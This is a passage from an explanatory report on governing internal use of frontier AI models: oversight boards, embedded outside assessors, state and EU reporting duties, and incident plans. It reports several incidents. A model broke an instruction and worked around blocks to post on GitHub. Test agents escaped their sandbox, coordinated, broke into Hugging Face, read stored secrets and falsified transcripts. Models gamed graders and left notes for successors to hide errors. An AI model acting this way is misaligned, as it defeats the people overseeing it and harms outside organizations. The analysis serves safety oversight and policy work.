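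This committee has some legal backing that a purely voluntary board would lack. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the agreements. The most important, in the campaign's view, is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI can't repeal that duty as easily as it could an internal policy, but it's unclear whether a prosecutor could prove that a director had considered revenue.

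Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust can influence who runs the company, but that is very different from approving a particular model for use by particular staff.

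Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework named the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that could review the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Such councils can have more expertise than any outside board, and they hear about problems sooner, but their members work for the company whose plans they review.

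None of these arrangements, as the companies have described them, clearly requires an independent body to approve a model before employees use it. They mainly provide expertise and accountability within the company, so a company that wants to follow the primer would have to add independent approval.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors can make up for some of this if they have enough access. For years they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

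OpenAI made a second promise that month in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary, with provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its new assessments as supporting its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. Mowshowitz thinks that claim is plausible but points out that OpenAI left Altman's pledge, which went further, out of its announcement.

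The four agreements of 16 November 2026 differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months, restricted to agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
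| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, with no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR may set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will review how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. Mowshowitz reports that Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. That assessment would come closest to checking the work of a board like the one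 in the primer. Goodfire will publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like a contract job.

Apollo's agreement includes four claims. The one most relevant to internal deployment is that models have not attempted subversion while staff were using them. The others concern training, tests and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The worry about successors has some basis, because OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

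For this work, Apollo gets relevant code and data, along with the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards where available. It can also question unfinished versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material looks bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

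Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal deployment and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

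These rules are better than they first appear, because a reader who learns that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement about internal use at least knows where to be suspicious. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. But the right doesn't help with problems Apollo never hears about, and the limits on interviews make Apollo more likely to miss problems.

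### Is this the access that Altman promised?

Altman promised "employee-like access", but the agreements provide much less. Employees can informally ask a colleague about a strange result, but OpenAI has to be involved before Apollo's assessors can have a substantive conversation with anyone outside the approved group who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale criticized the lack of access to Slack and said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all. She values interviews because employees can tell assessors what they have missed.

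Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the restriction is real. The article also reports that outside researchers had six days on site in total to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which makes the assessors' four months a clear improvement. Those researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

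Some of the sharpest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, who is also listed as a primer author, recalled assessors negotiating over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw the process from inside. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI said it fired them over improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell assessors.

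OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and they can use a set procedure to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI has also published protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

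Both accounts can be true. The assessors will see material that outsiders have rarely seen, and security is a legitimate reason to limit who reads what. But it is a weak reason to choose which employees may talk, since the company already trusts all of them with its secrets. Apollo believes that truly independent checks need employee-level access and calls the pilot an ambitious first step, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*.

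Apollo's position is also awkward because it advised companies to bring in outside experts, and a company has now brought it in as one. If Apollo reports that the pilot worked well, it is also praising its own policy and improving its chances of further access. Apollo had worked with OpenAI before, testing training methods meant to prevent scheming. Some of the results were uncomfortable for OpenAI, including evidence that models increasingly put the grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning continued. That record counts in Apollo's favor, but findings for which it publishes the evidence still deserve more weight than its overall verdict on the arrangement.

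A bigger problem is that nobody is assigned to check OpenAI's decisions. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessments tests whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments. Apollo may find that a model never attempted subversion during internal use and still not ask who approved that use or whether anyone ignored an objection. The assessors also have no vote on whether staff may use a model.

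The board proposed in the primer could fill this gap by hiring assessors itself, since Stix and colleagues would let it require outside assessments. In the invented company, the board asks an outside firm to check M's accounts, permissions and exceptions on 1 May against the usage policy. The firm chooses whom to interview and delivers its report to the board before any executive sees it. The report lists four accounts that should have expired in April, and the board closes them the same day.

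## Sharing information about internal models with governments

The primer proposes that the board that approves a model for internal use also decide whom to tell about it. The most important recipient outside the company is a government agency, which may have to respond if the company loses control of the model. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues expected companies to share this information voluntarily. California made some of this sharing mandatory that September, and New York and Illinois followed.

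### What the agency receives, and when

Stix and colleagues recommend that the company give the agency the system card and usage policy before staff start using the model. Officials could then check later whether the company followed the policy. If a model might threaten national security, the company would also share its test results, a description of the safeguards and who applied them, and a safety case.

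The safety case takes the most work. For M, it would have to show that M is unlikely to cause a catastrophe while it writes research code under the usage policy. Part of the argument would be that the monitor and the engineers caught 97 of 100 test attempts to get a change past them. An official can check how much this proves. If each harmful change has a 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

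1 − 0.97ᵏ

This is about 26% for ten attempts and 50% for 23. The safety case therefore can't rest on review alone. The official should ask how soon the company would notice a bad change and whether the company could undo it.

In January, the invented company adopted a rule requiring it to open a file with the agency for any model that may propose changes to training code. It sends M's file in stages.

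| Date | What the company sends | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The safety framework with its tripwire, the oversight framework, and a forecast of M's abilities | Find someone qualified to read the rest |
| 6 March | M's system card, the results of the 300 tasks, and the test of the safeguards | Ask for more tests |
| 9 March | The board's decision, the usage policy, a list of account holders by role, and the safety case | Raise objections before access opens on 10 March |
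| 4 May | The outside firm's report on accounts and permissions | Compare the policy with actual use |
| 8 June | New test results, with either a new policy or confirmation that access has ended | Decide whether to keep following M |

The company sends most of the evidence earlier because nobody can study a safety case properly in a day. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility of letting the agency veto internal use in high-stakes cases. The company would then have to allow weeks for the review.

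The primer doesn't specify who decides that a model has become a national security matter. The agency can't decide, since it may not know the model exists, and the company has an obvious reason to decide late. M's company avoids this problem because its rule depends on whether M has a certain permission.

### What companies could get in return, and what could go wrong

Companies take a risk when they share information about their internal models, so Stix and colleagues suggest that governments offer them something in return. Governments could guard a company's data centers, assign analysts to study threats to it, and give it priority help during a break-in. They could also supply power from utilities they control, provide land, and speed up permits. Companies had already asked for some of this. Anthropic wanted the United States to add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 and to grant AI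 staff security clearances faster. Developers had also asked the government to protect their models' ability to learn from copyrighted material.

Security is the best of these offers because the government cannot design protection for a model without knowing what it can do and how the company uses it, and few companies can defend against a foreign intelligence service alone. Energy is a weaker inducement because a government that wants its companies to lead in AI may supply the power anyway, which leaves it with less to offer in exchange for safety documents. The primer's list also includes exemptions from regulation, which could leave the public worse off if a company were exempted from one safety rule for sharing documents about another.

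All of these benefits create a risk of favoritism. Officials who have given a company land and electricity have a stake in its success, and may not want to read that its model conceals violations. They could also reward companies whose leaders they like. A small developer with little to offer might get less help with security even if its model would be just as dangerous if stolen. It would help if the agency that reads the documents had no say over permits or electricity, and if every developer that sent the same documents got the same terms.

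M's file would also be worth stealing, because it contains details that the company keeps out of its public summary. The company can limit the damage from a leak by sending the agency only a summary and letting cleared officials read the details at the company's offices. The agency then has no copy of the full documents, so the company should give it a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that stops matching if anyone changes the text.

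Finally, the government needs experts to read the files. If six developers each send files on four models a year, and an expert needs three days for each file plus half a day for each of its four updates, the reading takes 24 × 5 = 120 working days, or about half a year's work for one person. A very small staff could therefore read everything, if the agency could find and keep people with the necessary expertise. Repeating the companies' tests would take a far larger staff. An agency that collects files it can't assess may do harm, because after an accident the company can say that the government knew.

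### Pathogens, chemicals and pesticides

Stix and colleagues looked at seven industries to find out how governments oversee dangerous products before they go on sale, and concentrated on three in the United States. They chose these three because accidents in them can cause harm that spreads quickly and widely and is hard to reverse.

A laboratory must be registered with the Department of Health and Human Services before it can possess ebolavirus or certain other dangerous agents for any purpose. It must submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment.

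A manufacturer that wants to test an unregistered pesticide needs an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its application includes the results of any appropriate earlier tests on the target organisms, other plants and animals, and the environment. The EPA can refuse the permit if the data are insufficient.

The third case is test marketing, in which a manufacturer supplies a limited amount of a new chemical to a limited number of potential customers to test demand. The manufacturer has to apply for an exemption from the usual notice and show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk to health or the environment. In the application, the manufacturer states the largest quantity it will make, how many people will receive the chemical or be exposed to it, how long the trial will last, and how the trial differs from both research and full production.

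These rules support the primer's main point. Because the danger begins when someone possesses or uses the product, the law applies before any sale, and the applicant must first provide evidence of safety. The limits on who may use the product and for what purposes are also easy to adapt to a usage policy like M's.

Stix and colleagues deliberately focused on industries where an agency already oversees the use of products before they are sold. Their examples show that such oversight can work, but they are much weaker evidence that it is normal in dangerous industries.

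The chemical rule that best matches M's situation is also the least helpful to Apollo Research's case. A manufacturer that makes small quantities of a new chemical solely for research doesn't have to notify the EPA. It only has to assess the health risks and warn employees and others who may come into contact with the substance. M's developer could argue that a model which writes research code deserves the same exemption. But the exemption covers only as much of the chemical as the research reasonably requires, and it's hard to describe a model that 150 people rely on every day as a small quantity. The argument still has some force because those people are doing research.

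The comparison fails in other ways too. A chemical stays the same between the laboratory and the trial, whereas developers may train M further every week. M may also behave better when it notices a test, which a pesticide can't do. The health department can list dangerous agents by name, but nobody can list dangerous models before they exist, so lawmakers have used the amount of computing power in training as a substitute. Most importantly, the primer leaves out the agency's power to refuse permission, which gives applicants a reason to do the paperwork well.

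Research reactors may be a better guide, although Stix and colleagues discuss them only in an appendix because accidents there are usually more localized. A reactor that sells no electricity still needs a construction permit and an operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its operator has to report incidents and admit inspectors. Unlike the AI laws, the commission's rules set a threshold for facilities that do both research and commercial work. Such a facility needs the commercial type of license if more than half of its yearly cost goes to commercial purposes other than research.

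### How over 20 legal texts use the word "deploy"

If a law regulates companies that "deploy" AI, a developer that uses a model only internally might claim that it hasn't deployed it. Most of the texts Stix and colleagues reviewed leave room to reject this claim, some more clearly than others.

Three federal bills and one from Vermont explicitly counted a company as a deployer if it operated an AI system for its own use. Vermont's bill would have required a risk assessment before deployment and test results one, six and twelve months later. Colorado's AI Act defines deploying as using a high-risk system. In a Texas bill, to deploy meant to "put into effect or commercialize", and Stix and colleagues infer from the word "or" that deployment includes more than sales.

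The reading is reasonable, but the texts carry little weight because only three of the 18 that Stix and colleagues list in support had become law: the EU's AI Act and two Colorado statutes. The three federal bills lapsed when the 2023–2024 Congress ended, before the primer appeared. Virginia's governor had vetoed one of the state bills in March 2025.

Many of the state texts also regulate automated decisions about people. The primer's example is a Washington bill that might make a developer liable for discrimination if its AI assigned tasks unfairly among research engineers. M writes code and makes no such decisions, so even the broadest reading of "deploy" would not bring it under these rules.

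Legislators in California and New York have since taken a different approach. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and cover internal use in separate clauses. This is better drafting because companies don't have to guess whether a court will extend the definition to internal use.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act applies when a provider places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Stix and colleagues conclude that a company could come under the Act by giving a system to its own staff in the EU. Kwon and Casper read the definition the same way.

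Both papers also have to address the exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development, but only before the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service, so it would not exempt M's developer after 10 March, when staff get access. Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, is a more serious obstacle. It excludes systems that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. Stix and colleagues cite nine judgments of the EU's courts to show that a recital has no binding force and can't override an article, and conclude that Recital 25 creates no exception.

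The primer is right about recitals, but its argument fails as written because Article 2(6) contains the same exclusion, and one article can limit another. The exclusion covers systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

Its conclusion may still be correct, because the exclusion is narrow. Kwon and Casper believe the exclusion is meant for things like *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, and not for using AI to speed up the development of commercial models. M is a general model that helps its developer build products, so it fails the "sole purpose" test on this reading. A laboratory that has no products and builds a model only for research would have a better claim to the exclusion, though these boundaries remain untested.

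A second obstacle is the Act's distinction between models and systems. The Act has special duties for general-purpose models, but Kwon and Casper point out that Article 2(1)(a) mentions such models only in connection with placing them on the market. To address this, they cite Recital 97, under which a provider that builds its model into a system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. But anyone who dismisses Recital 25 as non-binding should be cautious about relying on Recital 97, since it is also a recital.

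Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models contain much the same exemption. M's developer could argue that research code is not essential to anything it sells today. A regulator would have a good rebuttal if M writes training code for the next commercial model, but the developer's argument looks stronger if M only runs safety experiments.

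The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers of these models can comply. Companies that sign it promise to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They set their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company could describe internal use as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards.

The most detailed document under the Code is the Model Report, which a company must provide when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that for a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their own reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the company should have to provide a Model Report too. A signatory that wants to be sure it complies should prepare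 one before its staff in the EU start using the model.

### What American law requires

No federal law in Kwon and Casper's review governs internal use. The proposal they examine, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the Act enforces compliance by banning non-compliant deployment, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that never released its model could therefore ignore the requests without triggering the ban.

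The states have gone further. Their laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The examples below assume that M and its developer meet both conditions.

| Law | In force from | Main duties on internal use | Who receives or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework that covers internal use, and send confidential risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general |
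| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework that covers internal use, and have an independent auditor check compliance every year | Emergency management agency, attorney general |

All three states also require transparency reports at release and notices of serious incidents.

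California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify how often the developer must make one. The developer's published framework partly fills this gap, because it must describe how the developer assesses and manages this risk, and the developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. A developer that promises monthly assessments therefore has to carry them out, but it could also promise little and have little to summarize. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose.

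The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company that barely exceeds the revenue threshold, this is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post, observes that the act suddenly makes the emergency office, Cal OES, an important governing body for frontier AI. Developers submit their summaries through the same portal that the public uses to report incidents, which is described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries therefore go to people who know about cyberattacks, but reading a control evaluation takes different skills.

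Cal OES must restrict the summaries of internal-use risk to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The act requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports and publish an anonymized account of them every year from 2027, but it doesn't require either for the summaries. There appears to be no public account of the summaries, so outsiders can't tell how many Cal OES has received or whether anyone has read them.

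The act also lets state officials forward incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The clause names no other kind of report, though Kwon and Casper describe this power as if it covered reports in general. A summary about M could therefore stay with a few people at Cal OES even if a federal agency needed it.

A federal contract could reduce the information California receives, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a company accepted secrecy terms in return for federal help with security or energy, it might be able to withhold its summaries from the state. This is a good reason for any such partnership to permit reports to other governments.

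New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act copies much of SB 53 but makes several improvements. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, the new office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. From 2028, the office can include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety in its yearly report, so it could publish an anonymized overview of internal use.

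New York has also dealt with the cost of staff by having large developers pay for the office in proportional shares, which makes the office less dependent on the state budget. These developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and people to contact, but not its models.

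The maximum penalties under New York's RAISE Act are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million.

The confidentiality clause may not cover the summaries. It exempts reports on internal-use risk under section 1421 from public disclosure, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a mistake made in adapting California's text, and the intention is clear enough, but a developer should ask the office to confirm that its summaries are protected before sending anything sensitive.

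Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York does. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists risks from internal use among the subjects that the published framework must address, so the audit should cover internal use too. Among the three states' requirements, this audit comes closest to the outside check on M's accounts in the invented example.

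An auditor can do little with a vague promise, so the audit will only be as demanding as the framework. The state will also have to act on what the auditors find. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private citizens can't sue under the law, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general and the emergency management agency.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

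Kwon and Casper find the same weaknesses in the EU and American texts they examined. The laws are unclear about which internal uses they cover, the checks come at fixed times while models keep changing, and regulators can't see for themselves what a company is doing.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". Neither act defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether the requirement covers the use of M. Only 150 of the company's 2,000 staff use M, and only 20 of them can use it as an agent, but those 20 work on the code that will produce the next model.

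Kwon and Casper overstate the problem by treating this word as the threshold for regulating internal use. The word appears only in the clause on reviewing assessments before a decision. The duties to manage internal-use risk and to send summaries don't contain it, so M's developer can't avoid them by limiting the number of users. New York's office can make rules and may be able to clarify the term. A test based on the share of training code that a model writes would be more useful than one based on the number of users.

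The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap for the primer's purposes. Both acts require a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade control, or commit an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This covers much of the primer's loss-of-control scenario, but very little of its scenario about political power. If an executive personally directed M to hack a rival's computers, the attack would fall outside that part of the definition because a human was overseeing it.

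**Fixed dates.** A summary every three months is frequent by the standards of regulation, but a company may use a model internally for less time than that before its release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a developer reports every 13 weeks and the timing is random, the chance that a reporting date falls within a six-week period is

6 / 13 ≈ 46%

So in more than half of such cases, a state that relied on the schedule would learn about the internal use only after the public knew about the model. The company times M's file to the decision rather than the schedule, so the agency receives it before anyone has access.

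Further training between reports is also a problem, as it was for M's tests. Kwon and Casper note that both acts let the company decide which changes are large enough to disclose. The EU's Code handles this somewhat better, since new tools or more computing power at run time can oblige a company to update its Model Report. But the company still judges whether a change is material. It could dismiss each of twenty small changes as trivial, unless it also sets a limit on their total effect.

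Before an agency can demand information, it has to know that the law applies, which depends on facts such as how much computing power the developer used. Kwon and Casper point out this circular problem in the federal bill, under which officials could obtain a model's weights but would first have to know which developer to ask. New York's disclosure statement partly solves the problem by identifying the developers.

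A developer that reports on time still sends only a summary. M's developer could write, perhaps accurately, that it had found a risk of concealed violations and reduced it to an acceptable level, but an official would not learn that the safeguards had missed three of 100 attempts. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing this requires someone to discover that a statement is misleading. California protects certain employees who report violations, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

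The independent audits in Illinois are the best remedy so far, because an auditor can compare the company's account with its records. The state could strengthen the audits by having auditors check a sample of the company's unannounced internal models.

Without waiting for better laws, M's developer can attach the system card and test results to its California summary and send them on 9 March instead of at the end of the quarter. It should first ask Cal OES whether the exemption from public records requests covers the attachments, since the act mentions only the report of the risk assessments.

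## Incident plans, and what the 2026 incidents show about them

An agency that has read M's file knows what the company promised, but if M gets out of its isolated environment on a Saturday night, the agency also needs to know whom to call, who can shut M down and who will warn the people M might harm. Stix and colleagues' fifth recommendation is to decide these things in advance, on the assumption that some threats will get past the other four layers. Several developers disclosed incidents in 2026 that can be used to check how much such a plan, and the rest of the primer, would have helped.

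### Emergency plans and what triggers them

Stix and colleagues call the document a *disaster resilience plan*. Governments, companies, outside experts and national AI safety institutes would write it together, using the safety case that the company prepares before internal deployment. It would specify who is responsible for what in an emergency, which powers they have, and how they can contain the damage. Ideally a government agency would hold the plan. After an incident, the agency would analyze the cause and could request remedial action. The primer doesn't explain what happens if the company refuses, and a real plan would have to cover that.

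The plan can't help if nobody notices the emergency, so companies and governments would set up incident monitoring, partly with the same tools that enforce the usage policy. Stix and colleagues define an incident as any event that invalidates the safety case or weakens a claim in it. In the invented example, M's safety case claims that M can't reach the internet. Suppose a log shows on 20 April that M has downloaded a software library from a public website. The download harmed nobody, but it is an incident because it shows that the claim was false. The company can no longer rely on any argument that assumed M was offline.

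This definition covers failures before they do damage, unlike a definition based on harm. The state laws on incident reporting have a much higher threshold for reporting. According to Mackenzie Arnold, an AI law specialist quoted in Transformer, the break-in at Hugging Face apparently would not have been reportable under the California, New York or Illinois statutes.

The definition depends on the safety case making specific claims. Hardly any event would contradict a claim that M is "unlikely to cause serious harm", whereas "M cannot reach the internet" can be clearly disproved. The definition may also be too sensitive, because Stix and colleagues want every such incident to trigger the plan. If officials got an emergency call whenever a test result dropped by two points, they would soon start ignoring the calls. It would be better to report weakened claims routinely and save the emergency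 plan for when containment fails.

Stix and colleagues also want protected channels for whistleblowers. An independent third party would run a secure, anonymous reporting platform and pass reports to the board and, where necessary, to government agencies. Clear rules would prohibit retaliation, including demotion, reassignment and harassment, and set penalties for it. Outside evaluators who kept to the law and their agreements would have the same protection, which matters more now that assessors work inside OpenAI. Stix and colleagues warn against relying on whistleblowers alone. A reporting channel helps when an employee knows about a danger and managers won't act, but it helps less when the people who have seen something don't realize how serious it is, which seems to have been part of the problem at OpenAI before July 2026.

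### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI's long-running model was already in limited internal use when it broke an explicit instruction. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked outside access, whereas earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

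OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. A competitor's model thus used a discovery made by OpenAI's unreleased model. The harm was slight, but the case shows a limit of any emergency plan, since shutting down a model doesn't take back what it has already published.

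OpenAI disclosed the incident on 20 July 2026. According to Transformer, this was apparently at least ten weeks after it happened, and in the meantime OpenAI had announced the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning any misbehavior. OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, though no law required it to, and later restored limited access.

Because access was limited and monitored, OpenAI found a problem that its earlier tests had missed. The layers inside the company worked roughly as the primer says they should, but outsiders learned about the problem late.

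### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case, described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), began as a routine test of hacking ability. Agents were supposed to exploit software flaws inside an isolated environment, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Agents given these unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July.

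OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

There had been warnings for two months:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service.
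- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through that service. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and made repairs, and tests of this kind resumed on 7 July.

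If OpenAI had written a safety case for its test environment, it would surely have claimed that agents couldn't communicate or reach the internet. The note of 12 May, 60 days before the break-in, would have contradicted that claim and so counted as an incident under the primer's definition. But Stix and colleagues ask for a safety case before internal deployment, not before a test, so a company that followed the primer literally might never have made that claim.

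Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face, and it told the public a day later. The first intrusion was on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI told Hugging Face, though Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay at roughly ten. OpenAI did not know during those nine days that its own models were involved.

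The response to a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was also slow. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took administrator control of part of the company's research systems.

OpenAI's account of the cause supports one step in Apollo's loss-of-control scenario, in which training rewards a system for getting around obstacles. That step looked speculative in 2025. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or tampering with its surroundings, and that it did so more often as training went on. The evidence doesn't show the later steps of the scenario. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automated graders but little sign of attempts to deceive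 human reviewers.

The two published investigations don't entirely agree. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first notice that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no attempt it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These findings may concern different records, but an investigator has to know which logs to trust. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

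### Anthropic's three organizations

OpenAI's incident notice prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a model had reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

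Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the organizations and the testing partner on 27 July. The earliest evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's files for about three months, though the review took only about a day to find it. Anthropic also couldn't rely on the affected organizations to report the incidents, since Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three hadn't noticed.

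The three models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. A test for scheming would probably have missed this, because a model that believes it is attacking a practice target isn't hiding anything from its developers.

The incidents were also too rare for a small test to find. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected ones, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of seeing at least one case in 300 runs, the number in M's test, would be

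1 − (1 − 6/141,006)³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3%

A 95% chance would take about 70,000 runs. The true risk must have varied greatly, because it depended on mistakes in how particular environments were set up. Checking those environments would have taken much less work than running more tests.

### The Australian Medicare portal

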